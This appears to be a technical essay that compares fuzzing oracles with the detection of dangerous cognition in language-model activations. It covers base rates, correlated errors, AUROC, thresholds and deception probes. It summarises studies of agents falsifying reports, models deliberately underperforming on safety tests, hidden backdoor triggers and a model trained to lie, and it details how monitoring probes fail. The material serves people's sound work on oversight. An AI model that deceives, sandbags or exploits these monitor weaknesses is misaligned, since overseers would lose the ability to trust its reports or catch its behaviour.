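# Recognizing Dangerous Cognition in an Undirected Search of Model Internals

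## What a crash does for fuzzing and what a search of a neural network lacks

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, finds faults in software by running a program many times on random or malformed input and watching for failures. A tester can fuzz a program without knowing what it computes, because fuzzers usually look for crashes, which are obvious.

Researchers can search a neural network in a similar way. They can record the enormous quantities of intermediate numbers that a language model computes as it reads and writes, and look for structure without first naming what they want to find. This is an undirected search. It returns items of many sorts, and some may matter a great deal for safety, such as a pattern that goes along with lying or a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Nothing comparable to a crash distinguishes those items from the rest, so some procedure has to pick them out. Software testers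 call such a procedure an oracle, and they have almost fifty years' experience of how hard it is to get a good one.

### How fuzzing works

A rainstorm prompted the first fuzzing study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989). Miller, Fredriksen and So recount that one of them was working over a dial-up line when the weather put stray characters into the commands. They expected the noise but were surprised that it crashed standard Unix programs. So they wrote a random character generator, named it fuzz, and tried it on 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. They could crash 25–33% of the programs on any version they tested.

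Their procedure, with a few later refinements, is still the basic one:

1. Generate an input. Miller and colleagues used plain random characters. Many later fuzzers start from a valid file, alter it, and keep the altered versions that make the program run code it had not run before.
2. Run the program on that input.
3. Watch for a failure. The original scripts checked after each run for a core file, the copy of its memory that a Unix program leaves behind when it crashes.
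4. Save the core file and the input.
5. Reproduce the failure by running the program on the saved input again. The fuzz generator also accepted a seed for its random numbers, so a tester could repeat a whole stream.
6. Triage the results. Many inputs can trigger one bug, so testers group crashes by likely cause, rank them by severity, and cut each input down to the part that matters.

Fuzzing depends on checking each run for faults. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, call the component that does this the bug oracle, a program that determines whether a given run violates a given security policy. The same loop can find a different kind of fault if it is given a different oracle, but without any oracle it produces runs and no findings.

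### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a test oracle. Anyone can look up the right answers for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. But for most real programs, as *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) points out, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. Barr and colleagues found that research on generating test inputs had advanced much further than research on judging the results. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to read the outputs one by one.

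The same survey defines two properties of an oracle that help describe what a crash can and cannot do. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that a really is acceptable. An oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it misses no faults. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it raises no false alarms. A crash detector is close to complete but far from sound. This combination works well for fuzzing, because a tester who gets few false alarms can run millions of tests and act on every alarm.

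### Why a crash makes a good oracle

Almost every program has an unwritten requirement not to crash. Barr and colleagues class the crash as an implicit oracle, one that "requires neither domain knowledge nor a formal specification". They also explain why it suits random input. Most explicit requirements tie particular inputs to particular outputs. For example, a payroll program must deduct the right tax for a given salary. The rule against crashing covers all inputs, even nonsensical ones, so a tester can give the program anything without working out the correct response. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* page, which presents Miller's work, counts a program as passing even if it responds senselessly or quietly exits.

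Crashes are also easy to observe. The operating system ends the program with a fatal signal, which the fuzzer can catch without altering the program. Because the fuzzer has saved the input, anyone can usually reproduce the crash. This also lets a tool shorten the input automatically, by deleting part of it, rerunning the program, and keeping the deletion if the crash persists. That only works with an oracle that is fast and gives the same result each time.

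A crash also gives the tester a rough idea of its cause. The core file records which functions were running, and testers commonly group crashes by that record. Manès and colleagues warn that a program can corrupt its memory in one place and crash much later in an unrelated one, but the tester can still work backwards from the program's state at the crash.

How often a crash is a false alarm depends on where the tester feeds in the input. If random bytes sent through a program's normal input make it crash, the fault is almost certainly real, though Barr and colleagues note exceptions, such as systems designed to find crashes. But much modern fuzzing targets libraries, collections of functions that other programs call, and for those the tester must write a harness, a small program that makes the calls. A faulty harness can crash a library that has no bug. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation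 via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) cites false-positive rates as high as 94% in earlier work, and notes that project maintainers worried most about whether they could trust the reports. *MASFuzzer* (2026) examined 43 distinct crashes from its own fuzzer and traced 27 to misuse of the library. Even that label was open to dispute, since developers of the image library libtiff saw value in guarding against null pointers, while those of the subtitle library libass held the caller responsible.

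A crash is strong evidence when the program reached the failing state by a route it could take in real use, but much weaker evidence when the tester forced it there. The same caution applies to changing a neural network's internal numbers directly, including by adding noise.

### What a crash misses

Some memory errors don't crash the program. Manès and colleagues give the example of a program that writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites a pointer with another valid address. The program may finish and return a wrong result, and a fuzzer that watches only for crashes records a pass. To catch such errors, programmers built sanitizers, which add checks when a program is compiled and stop it as soon as it does something forbidden.

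The best-known one, AddressSanitizer, keeps one extra byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory to record which of them the program may access, as Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues explain in *AddressSanitizer*. The tool surrounds each object with a forbidden zone, quarantines memory that the program has released, and inserts a check before each read or write. In an example from LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, a program reserves space for 100 numbers, releases it, and then reads one of the numbers. The bad read might otherwise pass unnoticed, but the tool halts the program and prints the line where it happened, along with the places where the program reserved and released the memory.

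The sanitizer found over 300 unknown bugs in the Chromium browser, with a 73% slowdown. It misses reads so far out of bounds that they land inside another valid object. LLVM describes it as free of false alarms, apart from some cases such as a delicate check for container overflows that appears to be optional. A sanitizer turns silent faults into crashes, but only for classes of fault that somebody has already defined.

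Other faults break no memory rule, and the program runs, exits normally and gives the wrong answer. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, inspected 1,068 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone. Only 18.9% checked whether the library worked correctly. Deliberate faults are especially hard to catch through crashes. A competently written backdoor should not crash when it receives its secret key, as *ROSA* (2025) observes, so a crash detector will miss it.

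One remedy is differential testing, which runs two programs that should agree and looks for disagreements. Suppose one leap-year function accepts every year divisible by 4, while another also applies the rule about centuries. They agree on 1996, but on 1900 the first returns yes and the second returns no. The tester has found a bug without needing to know the correct answer, though someone must still work out which function is wrong. If both programmers had forgotten the century rule, the test would have found nothing. The results are also noisy in practice. *SmartOracle* (2026) describes simple differential oracles that flag every difference in output, and reports that most findings in a typical run are not actionable bugs.

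Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester states a relation that must hold between several runs and checks for violations. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* gives a simple relation for the leap-year function: the same year, entered twice, should give the same result. That would catch a function whose answer depends on leftover data in memory, but not one that gets 1900 wrong both times. A harness for the compression library C-Blosc2 uses a more useful check. It computes a checksum piece by piece and again in one go, and fails if the two differ, so no one has to know the correct checksum. *ROSA* uses an oracle of this kind to detect backdoors.

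The relation has to be right, because one that does not hold will raise alarms on correct code. Qian and colleagues had language models propose 3,475 relations for ten existing harnesses and judged 77.3% of them applicable.

Each of these remedies lets the tester detect more, but requires some prior knowledge. A crash detector works without any knowledge of what the program is for. A sanitizer needs a defined class of error, differential testing needs a second program worth trusting, and a metamorphic test needs someone to state what ought to stay the same. None of them certifies a program as safe. Donaldson moved from mathematical verification to fuzzing because fuzzing finds real bugs in very large systems, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) repeats Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

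### What a search inside a model returns

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the main tools work.

Take the sentence "The office password is under the keyboard", and suppose that at the token "password" some layer produces the activation (3, 4). Suppose also that the direction (1, 0) tends to respond to login credentials and the direction (0, 1) to workplaces. Directions like these, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing, are features. The activation is then 3 parts credentials and 4 parts workplace:

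(3, 4) = 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1)

Researchers don't start with a list of features. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns one from a large collection of activations. The SAE is trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of only a few directions from a large dictionary. For this token, it would return 3 for credentials, 4 for workplaces and 0 for the thousands of other entries. The training uses no labels, so SAEs are well suited to undirected search. A person or another model names the "credentials" feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

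A probe works in the opposite order. The researcher first decides to look for credentials, then collects sentences with and without them, labels the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier might multiply the activation by the weights (1, 0) and flag credentials if the total exceeds 2. Here the total is 3, so the probe flags credentials.

SAEs and probes only read activations, while steering and ablation change them. Steering by adding 5 times the credentials direction (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (8, 4). If the model then starts mentioning passwords in a conversation about gardening, the direction evidently influences what it writes. Ablation sets the credentials part to zero, which leaves (0, 4). If the model can then no longer repeat the password's location, the direction probably contributed to that ability.

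The researcher can have the credentials feature's direction, its name and its effects on behaviour and still not know whether it is dangerous. A model needs some representation of passwords to warn a user against emailing one, and it would need the same representation to steal one.

Part of the difficulty is that a search can return either a lasting feature of the model or a momentary activation pattern. The credentials direction is a lasting feature, available in every conversation until someone retrains the model. A momentary pattern belongs to one token of one conversation. For example, the credentials direction might be strongly active together with a feature for concealment while the model drafts a message to an outside address. The lasting feature is more like a line of code, and the momentary pattern is more like the state of a program partway through a run.

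An oracle needs different evidence to judge a lasting feature than to judge a momentary pattern. A researcher can gather thousands of texts in which a feature is active, steer with it and ablate it, then judge the part it plays across many uses. For a momentary pattern, the researcher has one set of numbers and its context, and must judge what the model is doing at that moment. The two verdicts can easily differ. A feature for deception may be active for innocent reasons while a model summarizes a detective novel, and a harmful pattern may consist entirely of features that look harmless individually. A dictionary also has a fixed number of features to judge, while a model in use produces new patterns with every token.

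### Early fuzzers for neural networks

Early work on fuzzing neural networks got around the oracle problem by looking for faults that are easy to recognize. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) made small random changes to a network's inputs and used the network's activations only to guide the search. If a changed input produced an activation far enough from all those seen before, the fuzzer kept that input as a starting point for further changes. The user supplied a separate test of whether the network had reached an unwanted state.

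Odena and Goodfellow tried three such tests. The first looked for NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when arithmetic has no defined result. In a classifier of handwritten digits that they had trained with deliberately unsafe arithmetic, the fuzzer found a numerical failure in all ten runs, while random search found none in 100,000 samples. The second, a differential test, compared a digit classifier with a copy that stored its numbers at lower precision. The two gave the same answers on all 10,000 standard test images, but for 70% of the images it started from, the fuzzer found a nearby image that they classified differently. The third used a blacklist of ten words that a small text-generating model should not produce. In 24 hours the fuzzer got the model to produce six of them, and random search got one.

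NaN is the closest to a crash in this set, since hardly anyone wants one in a network's output. The blacklist, by contrast, can catch only the ten words on it. Work on fuzzing network inputs has continued, for instance in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), but a good way to explore what a network can do does not provide a test for deception or a hidden goal.

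### Three questions for any oracle

Probes, anomaly detectors, automatic descriptions, steering and ablation have all been candidates for the role of the crash in fuzzing. Three questions distinguish them from a crash and from one another.

Two measures of false alarms matter, and people often confuse them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. In the *MASFuzzer* results, 16 of 43 crashes were actual bugs, a precision of 37%, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate what fraction of harmless runs crashed. When a search returns a very large number of items, precision determines how much of an investigator's time is wasted on false alarms.

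A method for recognizing dangerous results is circular if it depends on concepts that someone named beforehand. An undirected search is appealing because nobody has to specify the danger in advance. A researcher who sorts its results with a probe for deception has specified the danger, and may find little that a direct search for deception would have missed. Some methods are more circular than others, much as sanitizers and metamorphic tests require different amounts of prior knowledge.

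An oracle for neural networks should also be able to flag a threat that nobody foresaw. Miller and colleagues had no list of the bugs they would find, and one of them came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm had exploited. An oracle could avoid circularity and still fail this test. For example, a detector that flags unusual activations needs no named danger, but it will miss a new threat whose activations look ordinary. Fuzzers largely avoid this problem because so many unrelated mistakes lead to the same forbidden state. It is an open question whether neural networks have such a state.

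## How false alarms add up over a large search

An undirected search can return so many items that even a small false-positive rate produces thousands of false alarms. Whether these far outnumber the true alarms depends on three numbers: the prevalence p (the share of items that are dangerous), the detection rate d (the share of dangerous items that the oracle flags), and the false-positive rate f.

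### From error rates to precision

Out of N items, pN are dangerous, and the oracle flags dpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In an invented example, a dictionary has 1,000,000 features, 20 of them dangerous. An oracle catches 90% of the dangerous features and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore raises 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a precision of 0.18%. An investigator would have to check more than 550 flagged features for each dangerous one found. By comparison, *MASFuzzer*'s crashes had a precision of 37%.

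The same oracle would look excellent on a test set that was half dangerous and half harmless, with 99% precision. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) started with a balanced set like this to test whether language models could spot hidden agendas, such as covert advertising, in other models' answers. They then worked out what happens when such agendas are rare, and concluded that false positives dominate an audit unless the false positive rate is vanishingly small.

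Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. If the invented oracle caught all 20 dangerous features, its precision would rise only to 0.20%. Halving its false-positive rate, f, would instead double its precision. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 18 in a million.

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1990s. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders, the same prevalence as in the example. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer to soon learn to ignore the alarms.

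Axelsson could guess the prevalence, but nobody knows how many features of a real model are dangerous, and the number of alarms is almost no help in estimating this. The invented oracle would raise about 10,018 alarms on a dictionary with 20 dangerous features and 10,000 on one with none. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of prevalences. With 2,000 dangerous features instead of 20, the same oracle's precision would be 15%.

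Some statistical methods control the share of false discoveries without an estimate of prevalence. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied one to a small language model to find features related to the sentiment of movie reviews. For each of 512 features, Enkhbayar generated a synthetic copy that kept the correlations with other features but had no link of its own to sentiment. A feature counted as a discovery only if it predicted sentiment better than its copy by a wide enough margin. The method selected 129 features, of which no more than about 10% should be false if its statistical assumptions hold. But it requires labelled examples, in this case reviews marked positive or negative, and these can't be collected for a danger that no one has identified. The study also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, and a dangerous feature might well be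 rarely active.

### Adding a second check

One remedy is to check every alarm with a second oracle. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 16 of the 18 true alarms and about 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision rises to 14%, but the second oracle misses two of the real dangers that the first one caught. A third independent check would leave about 15 true alarms and one false alarm.

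*Agentic Security* (2026), which covers AI tools for penetration testing, expresses this as odds. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an item is dangerous by d/f, which here is 90. The odds start at 1 to 50,000 and rise to about 1 to 556 after one check and about 1 to 6 after two.

This all depends on independence. Suppose both oracles respond to language about secrecy. A harmless feature for surprise parties might set off both, and the second check would do nothing to remove it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two imperfect judges make the same mistake. If both have false-positive rate f and their errors have correlation r, the share of harmless items that both flag is

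f² + r × f(1 − f)

At a false-positive rate of 1%, f² is only 0.0001, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. The table applies the formula to the invented example and assumes the same correlation among the oracles' misses.

| Correlation between errors | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 200 | 7.5% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1,090 | 1.5% |
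| 0.28 | 17 | 2,870 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 18 | 10,000 | 0.18% |

The 0.28 figure comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who trained probes on 15 language models to judge whether claims were true. It is the average correlation between the errors of one type of probe on different models. Their probes were wrong far more than 1% of the time, so rarer errors may be more or less correlated. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which is still far too high for the second check to help much here. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) reports an even stronger link between the errors of two agents in a triage system. Each was wrong a little under 20% of the time, and both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. *Agentic Security* describes two prompts to the same model as a single detector that takes longer to respond.

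Oracles that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. They found that a probe on the model's activations agreed less closely with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 referrals and 500 final alarms. At most 500 of those exchanges were false alarms, but the precision can't be calculated without knowing how many of the 500 were real attempts.

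This system can tolerate many false alarms from its probe, since the probe only refers exchanges for a closer look. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Google with two thresholds. The probe alone classifies the clear cases, and a language model that takes more compute classifies those whose scores fall between the thresholds.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

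Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUROC, which measures only how well it ranks dangerous items above harmless ones. Suppose 2% of the harmless features in the invented example score higher than all 20 dangerous ones, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then 0.98, close to a perfect 1, but someone reading down the list from the top would go through about 20,000 harmless features before reaching a dangerous one.

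AUROC also does not change with prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) therefore argues for plotting precision against detection rate when harmless cases greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

A recent deception probe shows how large the gap can be. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressure to cut corners or mislead the user. A language model compared each agent's reports with a log of its actions, and any claim that the log contradicted counted as falsification. The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe for falsification on its activations.

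The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on a test set of 37 Gemini agent runs that contained falsification and 295 that did not. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 7 of the 37 (18.9%). At 2% it caught 21 (56.8%), and at 5% it caught all of them. These percentages are rough because so few runs contained falsification, but the detection rate clearly depends on exactly where the threshold is set.

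These false-positive rates also understate how often the probe would flag a harmless run. Zhang and colleagues set the rates per neutral turn (a turn is a single step of a run) but measured detection per whole run, and every turn is another chance for a false alarm. If turns were independent, a harmless run of 16 turns, the average in the benchmark, would have a 28% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting. For a run of 50 turns, the chance would be about 64% (1 − 0.98^50).

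The real share was probably much lower, because false alarms tend to cluster in a few unusual runs. The AUROC implies an upper limit. Pairing each of the 37 falsifying runs with each of the 295 harmless ones gives 10,915 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the probe ranked about 229 of them in the wrong order. At the 2% setting the probe missed 16 falsifying runs, so each harmless run above the threshold accounts for 16 of those misordered pairs. At most 14 harmless runs, or about 5%, could therefore have been above the threshold, provided that Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC over whole runs, as seems likely from their counts. The true figure for a new set of runs could be anywhere between these estimates, so a team that planned to review whole runs would need to measure it directly.

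Mixing up units can also put the threshold in the wrong place. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that scores a response by averaging its token scores. The released code had set the threshold using individual token scores instead of those averages. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the detection rate at a nominal 1% false-positive rate fell from 96% to 73.2%.

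### What a threshold is worth on new data

Researchers usually set a threshold by scoring a sample of harmless examples and choosing the value that only a certain share of them, say 5%, exceed. That threshold will falsely flag roughly 5% of similar harmless examples, but the rate may differ on other kinds.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internals to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The thresholds were set to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one leading detector then raised false alarms 12–27% of the time, depending on the model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but fewer attacks were caught. On the model Vicuna, a simple probe's detection rate fell from 76.5% to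 40.3%, because much of its apparent skill had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports a similar jump in the false-positive rate, from 5% to between 27% and 31%, when a threshold calibrated on one set of harmless prompts was applied to another. It also points out that calibrating on the right data will produce the intended false-positive rate for any scoring method. Even random scores would achieve it, so a detector with the intended false-positive rate may still catch very little.

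Recalibration is enough if the scores have shifted but still separate harmful from harmless cases. For example, the signal in *SpecGuard* (2026), a method for detecting backdoors while a model runs, still worked after a change from maths and code to summarization, though the best threshold moved. But sometimes the scores stop separating the cases. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.996–0.999 on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests, but they flagged between 48 and 69 of 70 harmless requests that each closely matched a harmful one. Choosing new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 23–33%.

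Very low false-positive rates are hard to verify. If an oracle raises no alarm on n harmless examples, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. The limit is about 1% for 295 harmless runs, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without an alarm. The rate is easier to estimate on a dictionary of features. If nearly all the features are harmless, the share that the oracle flags is a good estimate of f. However, researchers can measure the detection rate only on items they already know to be dangerous.

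### How much review people can afford

The tolerable false-positive rate depends on how burdensome an alarm is to check and how much harm a missed danger would do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of phone fraud, where a bank can accept more false alarms if each one leads to a callback before a large transfer than if each one blocks a routine call. In general, an alarm is worth checking if the precision multiplied by the harm that a true alarm would prevent exceeds the burden of the check.

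Suppose a person needs half an hour to examine a flagged feature. The 10,018 alarms in the invented example would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one person's work. That is 278 hours for each dangerous feature found. Two independent checks would reduce the total to 58 hours, but if the checks' errors had a correlation of 0.28, the total would still be over 1,400 hours.

A company might pay for 5,000 hours of review once, before releasing an important model. It could hardly do the same for momentary activation patterns, because a model produces them for as long as it is in use. If the same oracle screened a million patterns a day, keeping up would take more than 600 full-time reviewers. A team that could read only 100 alarms a day would have to lower the false-positive rate to about 1 in 10,000 and accept the resulting detection rate, or rank the patterns and read from the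 top.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they would add 100 false findings to at most 18 real ones. Someone reviewing a fuzzer's output usually has an input that reproduces the crash, which settles most doubts, but someone reviewing a flagged feature has a score and some texts in which the feature was active, which may not be enough to tell whether the alarm was right.

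## Probes for deception and harmful intent

A probe can give a reviewer more specific evidence than most alarms, because its score refers to a danger a researcher has named, such as lying. It reads activations the model has already computed, so it takes little extra computing and can cover every token the model writes. Most of the research concerns deception, which may not be detectable from the text alone.

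### Building a deception probe

Many deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests many variations of it.

Each pair of training examples contains the same statement after two different instructions. One instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a deceptive person. The researchers insert the statement as though the model had written it, so that only the instruction differs. They also drop the last five tokens. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" doesn't show whether the next word will be "largest" or "smallest", so the classifier can't succeed by checking whether the statement is true.

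Next, the researchers pick a layer, record the activation x at each remaining token, and fit a logistic regression. This turns the activation into a score z and then into a probability p:

z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the activation. The product w · x multiplies each weight by its matching number and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for activations from the deceptive instruction and near 0 for the others. With invented values w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (3, 4) from the password example gets a score of 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73.

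A probe scores each token, and the usual way to score a whole answer is to average those scores. Averaging can hide a short lie. If 10 tokens of a 100-token answer score 5 and the other 90 score −1, the average is −0.4, and an alarm threshold of 0 would miss the lie. Using the highest score instead would catch it, but would raise more false alarms on long honest answers, because any single token could trigger the alarm.

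The last step is to set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute chose one that gives a 1% false-positive rate on a model's answers to ordinary instructions. They also built a Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activation as it answers yes or no to a follow-up question such as "did you lie in the last message?" They trained this probe on a model instructed to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

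### Scoring the results of a search

A researcher can apply a probe to the activations in which an item occurs. For a momentary pattern, this takes only one calculation. For a lasting feature, the researcher compares the probe's scores on texts where the feature is active with its scores on other texts. A higher average on the first group shows that the feature tends to be active when the probe's score is high, but the feature may have a different role. For example, a feature for courtroom testimony could score highly on a deception probe just because witnesses sometimes lie.

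The other option is to compare the feature's direction v with the probe's weights w, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

Here |v| and |w| are the lengths of the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This comparison requires no texts, so a computer can use it to rank a million features quickly.

A classifier's weights don't have to point along the concept it detects, so a direction can have a high cosine with the weights and be unrelated to the concept. This can happen even with a cosine of 0.5, which is far above chance in 4,000 dimensions, where two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Suppose that lying increases the first number of a two-number activation, while the topic of conversation adds the same large, varying amount to both numbers. The best classifier subtracts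 the second number from the first to cancel out the topic, which gives weights of (1, −1). The lying direction, (1, 0), and the unrelated direction (0, −1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with these weights.

The comparison also requires a probe with a single direction. Some of the strongest recent probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, so they can only score activations. The main studies have also measured detection on models' answers and actions, not on dictionaries of features, so their results are a better guide to momentary patterns than to lasting features.

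### Different kinds of deception

The original probe generalized surprisingly well from the simple facts Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained it on. It had AUROCs of 0.96–0.999 on much more complex deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found does not affect these figures, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. But the probe also flagged some completely honest answers.

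Natarajan and colleagues tried the same recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten deception datasets, and the average AUROC was only 0.689. When they instead trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes may partly exploit quirks of their datasets, but the activations clearly contain enough information to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The direction learned from simple facts often failed to capture that information.

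Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and choices of tokens to find out what determines a probe's quality. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These percentages partly reflect how widely the researchers varied each factor, and on Gemma they tried only three layers. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. Judging by these figures, the subject of the facts does matter little, but a probe could depend heavily on the instruction without measuring intent.

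They next wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. The single probe that did best on average improved the mean AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 kinds for each dataset improved it by 0.108, to 0.797. The gains varied a lot:

| Test | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game with explicit instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
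| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts, under pressure to lie | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The matched figures are upper bounds, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Some of the advantage is real. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On new synthetic examples of each kind of deception, the matched probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases. But even the upper bounds on the harder tests are AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.697, which are far too low for sorting a large number of search results.

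Running all 16 probes at once would increase false alarms. If each had a 1% false-positive rate and their errors were independent, almost 15% of harmless items would trigger at least one probe. The real share would be lower, because many of the probes measured much the same thing. For example, the scores for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were closely correlated, although the counterfeiting scores were less correlated with the rest.

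A larger classifier does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole language models to answer whether they had lied, instead of training a probe on their activations. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, in which models flattered users, denied their abilities or invented reasons for an answer. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, the AUROC was only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

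Detectors transferred best between similar settings. One trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay, and combining more datasets did not help. Some of the labels may have been wrong, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it checked them. A model that changes its answer under pressure, for example, may simply be unsure. But wrong labels would also hinder anyone trying to build a universal detector.

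### Truth, or the answer the model was told to give

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the standard probe tended to score honest answers above deceptive ones. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, but a probe for overt lies does not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

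*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this kind of reversal can arise. In a simple game, the prompt contains a secret bit, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Secret bit | User | True answer | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

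Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The last two columns are identical in those conversations, so a probe for the true answer gets the same labels as a probe for the answer the task requires, and the two are the same probe. The researcher can't tell from the training data which answer the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

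With rivals, the two columns are opposites. Any pair of conversations that the probe ranks correctly for one column is therefore in the wrong order for the other, which gives

AUROC for the true answer + AUROC for the called-for answer = 1

If the probe tracks the answer the prompt calls for, its AUROC for the truth will fall below 0.5, even if the model still represents the truth accurately.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game, until it lied to every rival in the test. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. A linear classifier could therefore still read the truth without error, but someone with only the ally probe might have concluded that the model had hidden or erased it.

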